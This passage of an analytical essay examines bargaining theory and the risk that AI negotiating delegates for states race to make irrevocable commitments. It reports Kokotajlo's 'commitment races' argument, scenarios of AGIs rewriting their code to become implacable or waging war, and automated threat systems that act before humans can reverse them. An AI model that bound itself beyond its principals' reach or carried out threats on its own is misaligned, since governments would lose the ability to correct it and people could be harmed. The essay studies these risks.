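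Some of these equilibria begin with extreme demands that soften over several rounds, much as human haggling does. In Dutta's model, bargainers who know each other well agree at once. They are modeled as players who would never follow a plan if they could both gain by switching to another. AI delegates that had negotiated with each other many times might come to resemble such players, although the model does not explain how strangers become familiar.

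The length of a standoff also depends on how long commitments last. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two negotiators who commit to incompatible offers and then wait until one commitment decays. The faster commitments decay in this model, the more equal the final terms. Human commitments decay when governments change or the public loses interest. An AI negotiator's instructions don't decay by themselves, so a state would have to give them an expiry date.

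### Treaties that need everyone's consent

The fishing and river examples involve two states, but a climate treaty may involve nearly two hundred, and usually all of them must agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models commitments in group bargaining. In each round, every party can try to bind itself to reject any deal that gives it less than some share. Each attempt holds with probability ρ. If it fails, the party has a loophole and can accept less. A randomly chosen party then proposes a deal, and the others vote on it. If the vote fails, a new round begins, and the delay makes any deal worth less to everyone.

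Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which every party makes the largest demand that could succeed, betting that all the others will have loopholes. With ρ at 0.5, half of the rounds end in agreement when there are three parties, but only about 1% do when there are ten. No party wants to lower its demand alone, because it would have to give up its whole advantage to make room for just one more committed party.

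A better equilibrium may also exist, in which each party asks for an equal share and they agree immediately. It exists only if ρ is at least √(2/5), or about 0.63, for three parties, and at least 0.92 for ten. A party gains by asking for a little more when the others' commitments often fail, because it collects what they give up, but asking for more just blocks the deal if those commitments nearly always hold.

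More dependable commitments therefore make the good equilibrium possible and the bad one worse. When ρ is 0.9, three parties in the bad equilibrium agree in fewer than 3% of rounds. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the parties would choose, so a mediator might help them coordinate on the good one by proposing the equal shares before anyone commits.

The problem disappears under any rule short of unanimity, even if only one party can be outvoted. Whoever proposes a deal leaves out the party with the largest demand, so the parties undercut each other until nobody commits to anything and they agree in the first round.

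States can't easily adopt this solution. Requiring every party's consent guarantees that a treaty leaves none of them worse off, whereas under majority rule in the three-party model, one party ends up with nothing. Few governments would let others bind them on those terms. Miettinen and Vanberg mention the UN climate convention, the World Trade Organization and NATO among the bodies that face this difficulty, and cite Turkey's public demands when Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO. A treaty that takes effect once a set number of states have joined weakens the holdouts' position without binding them, but only if they lose something by staying outside, and a state can benefit from a cooler climate without joining a climate treaty.

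### What people did with the power to commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment on 288 students in Jena, Germany. The students played 16 rounds of the ultimatum game over €12, with a new partner each time. If the responder rejected the offer, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one group, nobody could commit. In the second, responders could first bind themselves, visibly and irrevocably, to reject anything below a chosen amount. In the third, both players could bind themselves at the same time.

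A purely selfish responder should commit to €10, since the proposer would do no better by refusing the remaining €2. No responder did this, and most committed to about half. When both players could commit, they converged on half even more closely. By the final rounds, nearly all commitments were for €5 or €6, so almost none clashed.

Being able to commit even made agreement more likely. Late in the experiment, the agreement rate was 21 percentage points higher when responders could commit than when nobody could, and 26 points higher when both players could. Almost no money went to waste in either case. Without commitments, proposers offered about 40% on average and became greedier over time, and responders kept rejecting the smallest offers.

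A dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain this on its own. A responder who can commit has almost the same power as a proposer who makes a final offer, yet the proposers asked for much more. Chlaß and Miettinen find two other explanations more convincing. One is reciprocity, since a commitment to more than half rules out an equal deal and invites retaliation. The other is that people care whether both sides have real choices, and so use their power more gently when it would restrict the other person's options. It may also have helped that proposers could see what a committed responder would accept, whereas those in the group without commitments had to guess.

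This is strong evidence against assuming that everyone with a commitment device will demand as much as possible, but weaker evidence about treaties. The students took several rounds to learn what others in the room considered normal, and efficiency rose by about two percentage points a round when both could commit. They were also dividing money, where an equal split is the obvious choice. Chlaß and Miettinen cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose how much they would lose by backing down. Learning whether the proposer had committed did not change how the responders used commitment, so people don't always become careful when a clash is likely.

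### Would AI delegates settle for half?

Language models learn from human writing, and many seem to have absorbed the norm of equal division. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two players claim objects without talking and lose points when they claim the same ones. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B behaved most like a cooperative agent and minimized clashes. It also got better results for both players than a smaller version did, whether the prompt told the models to be greedy or cooperative.

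It may also help if both delegates run on the same model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that the other players were copies of themselves and let them play once, without communicating. Two frontier models consistently did better than the equilibrium for players who choose independently, and in several kinds of game they came close to the best joint outcome. Most open-weight models achieved only part of this gain. However, rival states are unlikely to use the same model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on games including Nash's demand game and chicken, and found that cooperation varies with the company that made the model and the model's generation.

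Training could also remove any fairness a delegate started with. Ellingsen (1995), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, asked which strategies would survive if successful ones spread. When everyone knows the size of the pie, the winning strategy is to accept half or more and reject anything less. When the size is uncertain, insisting on half sometimes prevents a deal, so more flexible strategies survive, and greedy strategies then spread by exploiting them. Developers who trained delegates against each other on realistic treaties, where nobody knows exactly what a deal is worth, might end up with this mix of flexible and greedy strategies.

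A strong sense of fairness is not always an advantage either. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared how often people and language models would pay to punish an unfair division of 30 units. The models punished more often. People's punishment increased gradually with the unfairness, while the models' jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14. The models were also less sensitive to the cost of punishing. They included GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models, all of which have since been overtaken. Such a delegate would rarely demand 85, but it might reject a good treaty over a small inequality.

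A delegate that insists on half also needs a definition of half. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people are averse to a model offering less than an equal split when nobody can refuse its decision, but in those experiments everyone could see what an equal split was. An equal split is harder to identify when there are several issues, and a delegate that insisted on half of the river would rule out the swap that gives A and B 70 each. Two fair delegates can also fail to agree because they define an equal split differently. In the Jena game, splitting the €12 equally gives each player €6. Splitting the gains over a breakdown equally gives €7 to the proposer, who gets €2 if the talks fail, and €5 to the responder. If the proposer commits to €7 because it divides the gains equally, and the responder commits to €6 because it divides the total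 equally, their demands add up to €13 and the talks fail.

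## The argument that AI delegates would race to commit

The demands for €7 and €6 clash because each player commits without knowing the other's demand. A player who waited to learn it could avoid the clash, but would have to take what was left. The rules of the Jena experiment fixed when players could commit, whereas a state chooses when to commit and may be tempted to do so early.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this temptation could lead advanced AI systems to disaster, particularly systems that can rewrite their own code. He described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", but added a year later that he considered this one of the most important problems to think about. His argument concerns agents that choose every action by its expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone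 who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to believable threats unless doing so would invite too many more.

For the AI delegates of two states, the argument runs like this:

1. A party that commits first gains at the expense of a party that adapts to what it learns.
2. AI delegates can commit cheaply, and other parties will believe them.
3. A delegate can commit before it learns what the others have committed to.
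4. The earlier a delegate commits, the less it knows about the other side and about bargaining in general.
5. Nobody can undo the commitment afterwards.

If all of this holds, each delegate will commit earlier than is good for the two together, and some of their demands will clash. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a pot of money or pass it to the other player, and the pot grows with every pass. Both do better if they keep passing for a long time, but each does best by grabbing the pot one turn before the other would. Similarly, both delegates would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing while the other is still learning.

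He also describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately for everyone, she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

### What "first" means

Suppose A's delegate commits on Monday to accept nothing below 85, and B's delegate, unaware of this, makes the same commitment on Wednesday. A gains nothing by committing first. Now suppose B can work out on Monday, from A's published instructions, that A's delegate will commit on Friday. If B adapts to this, A gets the first-mover advantage four days before its delegate commits.

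The order that matters is the one in which the parties learn things. Kokotajlo describes each agent as learning about the others on its own timeline and giving way to whatever commitments it has learned about so far.

This means that a delegate that predicts its rival perfectly and then adapts can do worse than a crude one that never looks at its rival's code. If B's delegate reads A's code, finds a demand for 85 and always chooses its best response, it will settle for 35. A's government, expecting this, has a strong reason to write that demand into the code.

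An agent could also adopt a policy of always doing what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, which decision theorists call being updateless. Kokotajlo points out that this amounts to making a great many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent knows at the time. When he first came across the idea, he resolved to live by it from then on, and he is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

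### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in their demands before either sees that the other has done the same, and the demands then add up to 120%.

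The risk depends on the length of the delay relative to the period in which the parties might commit. Suppose each state picks a random moment in a 30-day month to lock in 60%, but drops the plan if it has already confirmed the other's commitment. With a three-day delay, both lock in 19% of the time, and with a one-hour delay, about 0.3%. But if both plan to commit within the first hour, they both lock in every time, even with a one-hour delay. Faster verification therefore makes bargaining safer only if the delegates don't speed up their commitments by as much.

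The Center points out that the other side can exploit an obvious repair, a promise to withdraw. Each delegate could demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made a clashing commitment, in which case it takes whatever is left. But if B reads this clause in A's commitment and commits to 90%, A's delegate withdraws and takes 10%. Without the clause, B would have settled for 40%. A therefore has a reason to leave it out, and B can reason the same way about its own commitment.

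Under a more careful clause, A's delegate would fall back to 50% instead of to whatever is left. B would then gain nothing by demanding 90%, because A's delegate would still hold out for half. But B would also have no reason to accept 40%, since it could commit to 50% and wait for A to fall back. A would protect itself but lose the advantage that demanding 60% was supposed to bring.

### Two honest ideas of a fair deal

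Like the players who demanded €7 and €6, delegates could clash even if neither wanted more than its fair share. In the fish and water example, (70, 70) looks fair by almost any standard, because the two states' positions mirror each other. Most real negotiations are more lopsided. Suppose A's payoff u₁ can be anything up to 100, and the most B can then get is

u₂ = 100 − u₁/2

with 0 for each if the talks break down. Raising A from nothing to 100 costs B only 50.

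The Nash solution, which is the deal from Nash's demand game, maximizes the product of the two states' gains over breakdown. Here the product is u₁(100 − u₁/2), which keeps rising until u₁ reaches 100, so it gives A 100 and B 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the deal on the Pareto frontier that gives each state the same fraction of the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than breakdown. That maximum is 100 for each state, so their payoffs must be equal. Solving x = 100 − x/2 gives about 67 for each.

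| What the delegates insist on | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist on the Nash solution | 100 | 50 |
| Both insist on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 67 | 67 |
| A insists on Nash, B on Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0 | 0 |

Both solutions have respectable arguments. A's delegate could say that moving from (67, 67) to (100, 50) raises A's payoff by half and lowers B's by only a quarter. B's delegate could reply that if the best available deals had been worth 100 in total, both methods would have given each side 50. The actual frontier offers B more at every level of payoff for A, yet the Nash solution still gives B only 50 and gives A the whole improvement.

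A is demanding 33 too much by B's standard, and B is demanding 17 too much by A's. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a hypothetical case in which two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, each resolve early on to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

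If the delegates had talked before committing, they might have settled on something like (83, 58). The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that even advanced AIs would necessarily agree on what is fair. States would also have difficulty because both solutions depend on payoffs that each government prefers to hide.

### Wouldn't a capable delegate see this coming?

Kokotajlo argues that foreseeing the disaster doesn't remove the incentive to commit early. People can foresee it, and a more capable machine presumably can too. But a delegate will weigh the danger of a clash against the benefit of going first, and that benefit will still push it to commit sooner than would suit both sides. The game of chicken in the previous section supports his argument, since two states that judged each other perfectly still ended up with nothing 9% of the time.

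Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, similarly argues that risking a damaging conflict may be worthwhile beforehand, even though everyone regrets the conflict once it has happened. He adds that skill at solving problems alone, or at cooperating when everybody wants the same outcome, doesn't guarantee skill at this sort of bargaining. People might also build bad commitments into early AI systems before any human or machine has understood the problem. He still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he disagrees with people who are sure of it.

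Another hopeful argument is that an AI gullible enough to believe "commit now, before the others do" would also believe many other silly arguments for haste, and so would never become dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The argument seems weak, because a hasty commitment can be a good bet for the party that makes it, even if it is bad for the two parties together.

Foresight helps more with a different drawback of committing early, which is that a binding demand rules out deals nobody has thought of yet. Suppose A commits to receive all of X and half of Y, and the delegates then discover that A could give B some of X in return for a port that A values more. The commitment forbids this trade. A could avoid the problem by committing to a payoff of 85 rather than to particular terms, but B can't see A's payoffs, so it couldn't check whether a given deal met the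 demand. A commitment that the other side can verify will usually have to name the terms, so a delegate that expects to find better terms later has a lot to lose by committing. The delegates described by the joint-gains hypothesis are good at finding unexpected deals, so they have a selfish reason to wait.

### Reputation cuts both ways

Giving in to a threat can invite more threats. A child who hands over lunch money today, for example, will probably face the same bully tomorrow. Kokotajlo accepts that in most ordinary situations this is reason enough to refuse, so threats aren't worth making. But he doubts that reputation would restrain AGIs as well as it restrains people. An AI could become implacable by changing its code, whereas a human usually becomes so only after a terrible provocation. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect to meet other powerful agents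 who would exploit weakness. And people still threaten and fight one another, especially where no authority stands above them, as is the case for states.

Reputation can also make the race worse. If a state is known for never backing down, others will believe its next demand, so it has a reason to hold firm even over a small fishing quota. Kokotajlo points out that repeated dealings can sustain very unequal arrangements if one side establishes early that it will punish any departure from them.

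The more formal work on AI bargaining doesn't settle how these effects balance. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents who prepare, make partial commitments and choose what to learn about each other before they bargain. DiGiovanni acknowledges that a two-agent model doesn't account for reputation, which is a big omission if the model is to apply to states, because they deal with the same neighbours for centuries.

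### Refusing to give in

B could take away A's reason for committing by refusing one-sided demands some of the time. Suppose A commits to demanding 85 when both could have had 70. If B accepts with a probability just below 70/85, or about 82%, A expects slightly less than the 70 it would have had without the commitment. A then has no reason to commit, provided it knows B's policy beforehand.

The policy leaves B worse off if A commits anyway. B gets 35 when it accepts and 0 when it refuses, so its expected payoff is about 29 instead of 35. If breakdown means a war worth −100 to each state, B has to refuse only about 8% of the time to deter A, but each refusal then starts a war. No parliament would decide at random whether to start a war, but a machine could be programmed to, and a government that wanted to deter bullying might see this as a reason to use one.

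DiGiovanni raises two difficulties with such a policy. First, A can use the same reasoning in reverse. B hopes A will think, "B has committed to refuse high demands, so I should make a moderate one." But A can commit to a high demand first and hope B will think, "A has committed to a high demand, so I had better accept." Second, B may suspect that some of its rivals have already committed to high demands, in which case refusing would only cause the negotiation to break down. Even if one delegate adopts a fair policy, he argues, its opponent won't necessarily reason the same way and adopt one too.

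B's policy also needs a benchmark. In the lopsided example, a delegate that refuses anything worse than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would punish a rival who sincerely asked for the Nash solution. Refusal works well against a greedy rival, but two delegates who both refuse on principle can fail to reach a deal both would have found tolerable.

### Choosing not to look

B could instead make itself hard to influence. If B's delegate never learns what A has committed to, A can't push B down to 35 by committing, so it has less reason to try. DiGiovanni describes an agent that avoids taking in information until it can make a well-designed commitment of its own. He notes that this is risky because the other agent may do the same. If both delegates refuse to learn what the other has committed to, they are back in the game of chicken.

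*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed a solution based on this idea. It considered a bargain between two artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that learn about each other by simulation. The post argued that neither needs to hurry, because each can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the other's commitment. Since neither can pressure the other by committing first, each should aim for a demand that is probably compatible with the other's.

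If the demands overlap slightly, graduated penalties keep the damage small. Suppose both sides commit to 51% of a pie and each initially gets 50%. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Those losses cause further shortfalls and further penalties, until both sides are left with 47%.

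The second penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, one side could demand 70% in the hope of meeting an opponent who asks for only 30%. If it met a normal opponent instead, it would still keep 49%, as much as a modest demand would have brought it. With the penalty, a greedy demand that fails leaves that side with less than a modest one would have.

In the Center's example, the same scheme leaves each side with 20% if both demand 60%. That is better than nothing but much worse than 50%, and once both demands reach two thirds, the penalties leave both with nothing. Under the scheme, a small mistake leads to a small loss, but avoiding larger losses still depends on each side guessing roughly what the other will demand.

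The author soon became less confident, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution would work at 75%. The worry was that two minds might accidentally imagine each other accurately enough for threats to work before either had committed. Three days later, the author described a possibly fatal flaw: if everyone makes an exception for opponents who committed to an ultimatum before they could have known about the exception, whoever commits early without thinking wins, and delegates again have a reason to race. The exception seems sensible because yielding to such an opponent avoids a disaster and can't have encouraged the ultimatum. The author still thought that graduated penalties might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

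Two superintelligences in different parts of the universe can avoid learning about each other's commitments by declining to simulate each other. States would find this much harder, because a law passed by A's parliament would be in B's newspapers the next morning. B could keep the news from its delegate, but A would then direct its threats at B's government, which would still see the news and could change the delegate's instructions.

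### How much of this applies to states?

AI's main effect would probably be to create a delay between one side committing itself and the other side knowing about it. When a parliament debates a law that limits what its negotiators can accept, embassies and journalists can follow the debate for weeks, so the other side usually learns what is coming before it is final. An AI delegate could bind itself in a second, while foreign inspectors might need weeks to confirm what it had done. Fast commitment is dangerous when combined with slow verification, as in the example of the 30-day month.

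The premise that nobody can undo a commitment is much weaker, since governments can repeal laws and switch machines off. A rival that expects this won't adapt, so a government gains little by committing first. But a government may still rush to commit if it wrongly thinks its rival believes the commitment. And a delegate with authority to carry out a threat could do so within minutes, before anyone had reversed the commitment.

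A foreign ministry also has decades of records on how its counterpart bargains, what it cares about and when it bluffs. The ministry would know far less about the counterpart's new AI delegate, so the first few years of delegation may be the riskiest. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) finds that most tests of AI negotiators let them make offers that don't bind until the other side accepts. Such tests can't show whether a delegate would rush to bind itself, so experiments don't yet offer much guidance.

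In ordinary diplomacy, reputation probably slows the race more than it speeds it up. A may grab 85 points' worth of fish and water this year, but it will need B's cooperation on something else next year, and other neighbours will have seen what it did. Governments can also join together to punish a bully, which is easier because there are fewer than 200 states and everyone can see who did what.

That restraint could disappear if one negotiation seemed likely to decide everything after it. A state that expects to overtake all its rivals permanently has little reason to care about their later opinion of it. The argument that delegates would race is therefore fairly weak for a fishing treaty, but much stronger for a one-off contest with enormous stakes, where delegates commit quickly and others are slow to verify the commitments. A struggle over superintelligent AI could be such a contest.

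### Early deals that both sides sign

States should sometimes commit early rather than wait. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will be strong. Similarly, an owner and an insurer can both gain from insuring a house, but not after lightning has struck it.

Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and one of them is about to gain a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose also that both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If each is equally likely to win, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is two tenfold increases above 1 and two below 10,000. An agreement to take 5,000 each would give both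 fifty times as much.

As the odds shift, the stronger side wants more. The other rows of this table apply the same formula to different odds.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Do both prefer an even split to the gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 90% | about 3,980 | about 2.5 | Yes |
| 95% | about 6,310 | about 1.6 | No |
| 99% | about 9,120 | about 1.1 | No |

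Even when one side is 99% likely to win, both sides would prefer some unequal splits to the gamble, but by then they gain little from agreeing. Once the result is certain, the winner has no selfish reason to share. Waiting for more information therefore destroys the opportunity for a deal, which is the opposite of what happens with one-sided demands.

The conclusion depends heavily on how the two governments value resources. If 10,000 units were worth twice as much to them as 5,000, the gamble would be about as good as an even split, and neither would gain by agreeing. A leader who cared mainly about coming out ahead of the other country might even prefer the gamble.

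In principle, a rule against premature commitments needn't forbid early treaties. When the United States and China sign a treaty before either knows who will win, each can still read exactly what the other is committing to. One-sided demands clash because the delegates don't know about each other's commitments, as when two of them lock in 60% each.

Negotiating an early treaty could itself set off a race to commit. At even odds, each side would rather accept any share above 100 units than take the gamble, so a huge range of splits is possible, and whoever commits first to a large share stands to gain hugely. Each side also knows that the opportunity is shrinking. Forethought's argument for reaching a joint deal quickly could therefore give each side a reason to commit quickly to a demand.

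Such a deal would also be hard to enforce, for the same reason as the promise in the territorial dispute. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, as long as each can observe the other and no single violation is decisive. They could also give AI systems the power to retaliate or to damage their own side if it cheats, or build a joint force to police the agreement. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. Some of these measures are automated threats, so if two states installed them hastily, each state's system could treat something the other state did as cheating.

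Forethought worries mainly that people might sign away too much before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

Several of its proposed safeguards suit private deals better than treaties. One is a test of whether a party understands what it is agreeing to, but it's hard to see who could set such a test for a government. A cap on how much each party commits would be easier to apply to states. Forethought suggests that individuals might stake at most 10% of their future resources, and two states could start by sharing only a small part of theirs. The parties could also agree that a future AI model may void the deal if it finds that one of them misjudged the terms badly, given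 what it could have known at the time. This would be risky for states, because the side that had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim it had made a mistake.

Forethought also proposes deals that cover only the next 20 years or so, with a commitment to negotiate again before they run out. A limited term makes signing early less frightening. But if one state is much stronger when they renegotiate, it will want new terms that reflect its strength. Both states can foresee this, so they may spend the last years of the agreement racing to be the stronger one when it ends.

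## Binding too soon in treaty history, and the rules against it

Governments rushed to bind themselves long before AI, so history offers a rough check on the premises of the race argument. The crises of 1914 and 1962, the Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles and the Washington Naval Conference fit those premises to very different degrees. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how often such races happen.

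### The mobilisation plans of July 1914

On 5 July 1914, a week after a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if the result was a European war. Historians call this the blank cheque. Germany gave it before knowing what its ally would demand, since Austria's ministers did not settle the text of their ultimatum until 14 July. According to Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914* in 1914-1918-online, the ministers chose terms that would make "a refusal almost certain" and gave Serbia 48 hours to answer. They held the ultimatum back until 23 July, when the French president was leaving St Petersburg by ship and could no longer easily consult the Russians.

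On 24 and 25 July 1914, Russia decided to stand by Serbia and secretly began preparing to mobilise, that is, to call up reservists and move them to the frontier by rail. Germany's war plan relied on beating France before Russia's slower army was ready, so each day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914), chief of the German general staff, warned the chancellor on 29 July that each mobilisation would set off the next. Russia ordered general mobilisation the following day, and Germany and Russia were at war by 1 August.

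Van Evera (1984) points out that Europeans increasingly believed attackers would win quickly, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger. A race can therefore start when both sides think going first brings an advantage, even if it doesn't.

In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate how far these steps forced the war. Trachtenberg stresses how badly the governments misread one another. Berlin thought Russia was bluffing, and Russia hid its preparations to gain time. A hidden commitment cannot deter anyone, just as the buyer's bet in Schelling's example was useless unless the seller knew of it. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, changed course only on 29 July, when he learned that Russia had mobilised part of its army against Austria. At three the next morning he demanded that Vienna negotiate, but Russia's general mobilisation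 followed the same day. In Trachtenberg's view, the military measures made governments willing to bargain but left them too little time to do it.

It is less clear that anyone was unable to retreat. On 1 August the Kaiser, wrongly told that Britain would keep France out of the war, asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the deployment had taken a year to plan. Hermann von Staab, the general in charge of the railways, heard about this exchange only after the war. According to HistoryNet, he was so insulted that he wrote a book in 1925 to show he could have moved a million men east in ten days. Staab had his department's honour to defend, and nobody tested his plan. But Moltke hadn't asked him, so the timetable may have bound Germany mainly because its leaders believed it did. France, meanwhile, held its troops ten kilometres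 behind the border to avoid any appearance of aggression. Another article in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, takes this as a sign that politics still came before military advantage.

Several historians reject the view that railway schedules forced leaders into war. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany preferred a continental war while it could still beat Russia, which would make the order of the mobilisations a distraction. Mombauer also thinks some leaders chose to risk war, and notes that Vienna had ruled out a purely diplomatic success in advance. On this reading, 1914 looks more like the territorial dispute, in which B attacks because A is arming, than like a commitment race. The race probably explains why the last week left so little room for mediation, but not why Vienna sent an ultimatum it wanted Serbia to refuse.

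Britain's conduct suggests that waiting to commit also has risks. Some historians argue that an early British promise to fight beside France would have made Germany accept mediation. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, could not make that promise because the cabinet was divided, and he also feared it would make France and Russia bolder. His limited mandate kept Britain from committing too soon, but it may also have let Germany keep hoping for British neutrality until it was too late.

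### Wilson and the Senate

Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles* recounts that President Woodrow Wilson negotiated the treaty himself and took no senators to Paris. He needed two thirds of the Senate to ratify it, and his Republican opponents had won control of the Senate in 1918. Wilson therefore committed himself to his allies before he knew what the Senate would approve. In Putnam's two-level game, the treaty he signed was outside his win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home.

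The dispute centred on Article 10, under which members of the new League of Nations would protect one another's territory against attack. The Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, would ratify only with reservations that limited this duty. Most Democratic senators thought these left the essentials intact and urged Wilson to accept them, according to Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty*. Wilson refused, and told Democrats to vote against any version that included them. President Profiles' *The treaty fight in the United States, 1919–1920* describes Lodge as equally unwilling to compromise on Article 10. The treaty without reservations failed in November 1919 by 38 votes to 53. With reservations, it won a majority of 49 to 35 in March 1920 but fell seven votes short of the required two thirds.

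Wilson and Lodge each knew what the other demanded and had months to compromise, but they still ended up with a result that most senators did not want. No verification delay caused this clash, and knowing about incompatible commitments is evidently not enough to resolve them.

The episode also counts against the premise that nobody can undo a commitment, because the Senate undid Wilson's. But this also hurt France, which had given up its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany in return for an American and British promise to defend it. When the Senate did not approve the American promise, the British one lapsed too. Ratification protects a state from its own negotiator, but the other side may already have made concessions in return for a promise that never takes effect. An AI delegate that searched only for terms foreign governments would accept could quickly repeat Wilson's mistake of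 agreeing to terms his own legislature would not approve.

### A public offer and a broken code

At the opening of the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, astonished admirals, politicians and some 400 journalists by naming 66 warships to scrap. They included the Japanese battleship Mutsu and four British battleships that existed only on paper, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). Hughes also proposed a ten-year freeze on building battleships and other large warships. According to Munson, a US naval officer, the head of the British delegation, Arthur Balfour, had to work out his country's policy while he waited to reply.

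This was a bold early commitment made in public, and it worked. Hughes offered to give up much of America's own building programme if the others cut theirs, so his opening was more a promise than a threat. He also left room for changes, and the delegates modified his plan and Japan kept the Mutsu. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference* lists Senator Lodge and the Democratic senator Oscar Underwood among the American delegates, so this time the negotiators included people who could win Senate votes.

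The Americans also learned what Japan would settle for. Japan asked for seven tons of large warships for every ten of America's, and Hughes offered six. According to the U.S. Army, a codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months, including Tokyo's instructions to its delegates. In the most famous message, dated 28 November, Tokyo allowed them to accept six if they had to. Hughes had already made his offer by then, but once he knew Japan's minimum, he could hold to six without much risk. The final ratio for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy was 5:5:3:1.75:1.75.

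The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, credits the codebreakers with out-negotiating Japan, but the gain was fairly small. The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons, so the difference between a 10:7 and a 10:6 ratio was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. An American critic at the time, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), dismissed the quarrel over the ratio as a distraction that hid Japan's real objective. Japan also obtained a ban on new American and British fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

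The Washington case supports the premise that moving first can be an advantage, but it weakens the idea that a commitment succeeds only if it is made without knowing the other side's position. The Americans could stand firm safely because they had good information. An AI delegate that could read its opponent's mandate would have the same advantage. A state that fears this might leave its true minimum out of its delegate's instructions.

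### The missiles in Cuba and in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis began with two commitments, each made without knowledge of the other. In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba and reveal them only once they were in place. On 4 September President Kennedy warned publicly that the "gravest issues" would arise if such missiles appeared there. He believed that none would, but they were already on their way. When American aircraft photographed them in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the month before that he didn't care. Because he had given the warning, he thought that doing nothing would now be more dangerous. This is about the closest historical parallel to the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of the two demands for 60%.

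Both leaders could still retreat, and on 27 October they found a way. Kennedy's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and agreed that American missiles would leave Turkey if Soviet missiles left Cuba, as the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* describes. The public terms were that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles in return for a vague American promise not to invade Cuba. On 30 October, according to Dobrynin (1962), *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding about Turkey, on condition that nobody mention any connection with Cuba.

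The model of public demands explains why secrecy helped. A leader who had promised voters firmness would have incurred an audience cost for trading away an ally's missiles, and Kennedy avoided it by hiding the trade. Khrushchev could show his colleagues the promise about Cuba, although he seemed to most of the world to have backed down. The trade also had to stay secret while it was carried out. The Wilson Center has published documents showing how American officials quietly persuaded Italy and then Turkey to give up their missiles over the following months.

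An AI delegate might find such a deal harder to make, because the features that would make its commitments believable, such as certified code and instructions that the other side can read, leave less room for a concession that must not be written down. Two governments could instead let their delegates exchange confidential promises inside sealed hardware, but each would then be relying on the hardware to keep a secret that could bring down a president.

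The outcome is weak evidence that such clashes are safe, since luck played a part. The US Navy was dropping depth charges to force Soviet submarines to surface, without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that the president worried most during these minutes. The crisis does show how much depends on leaders being able to change their minds. If either leader had set a machine to carry out his threat on schedule, Robert Kennedy's private talk with the Soviet ambassador would have achieved nothing.

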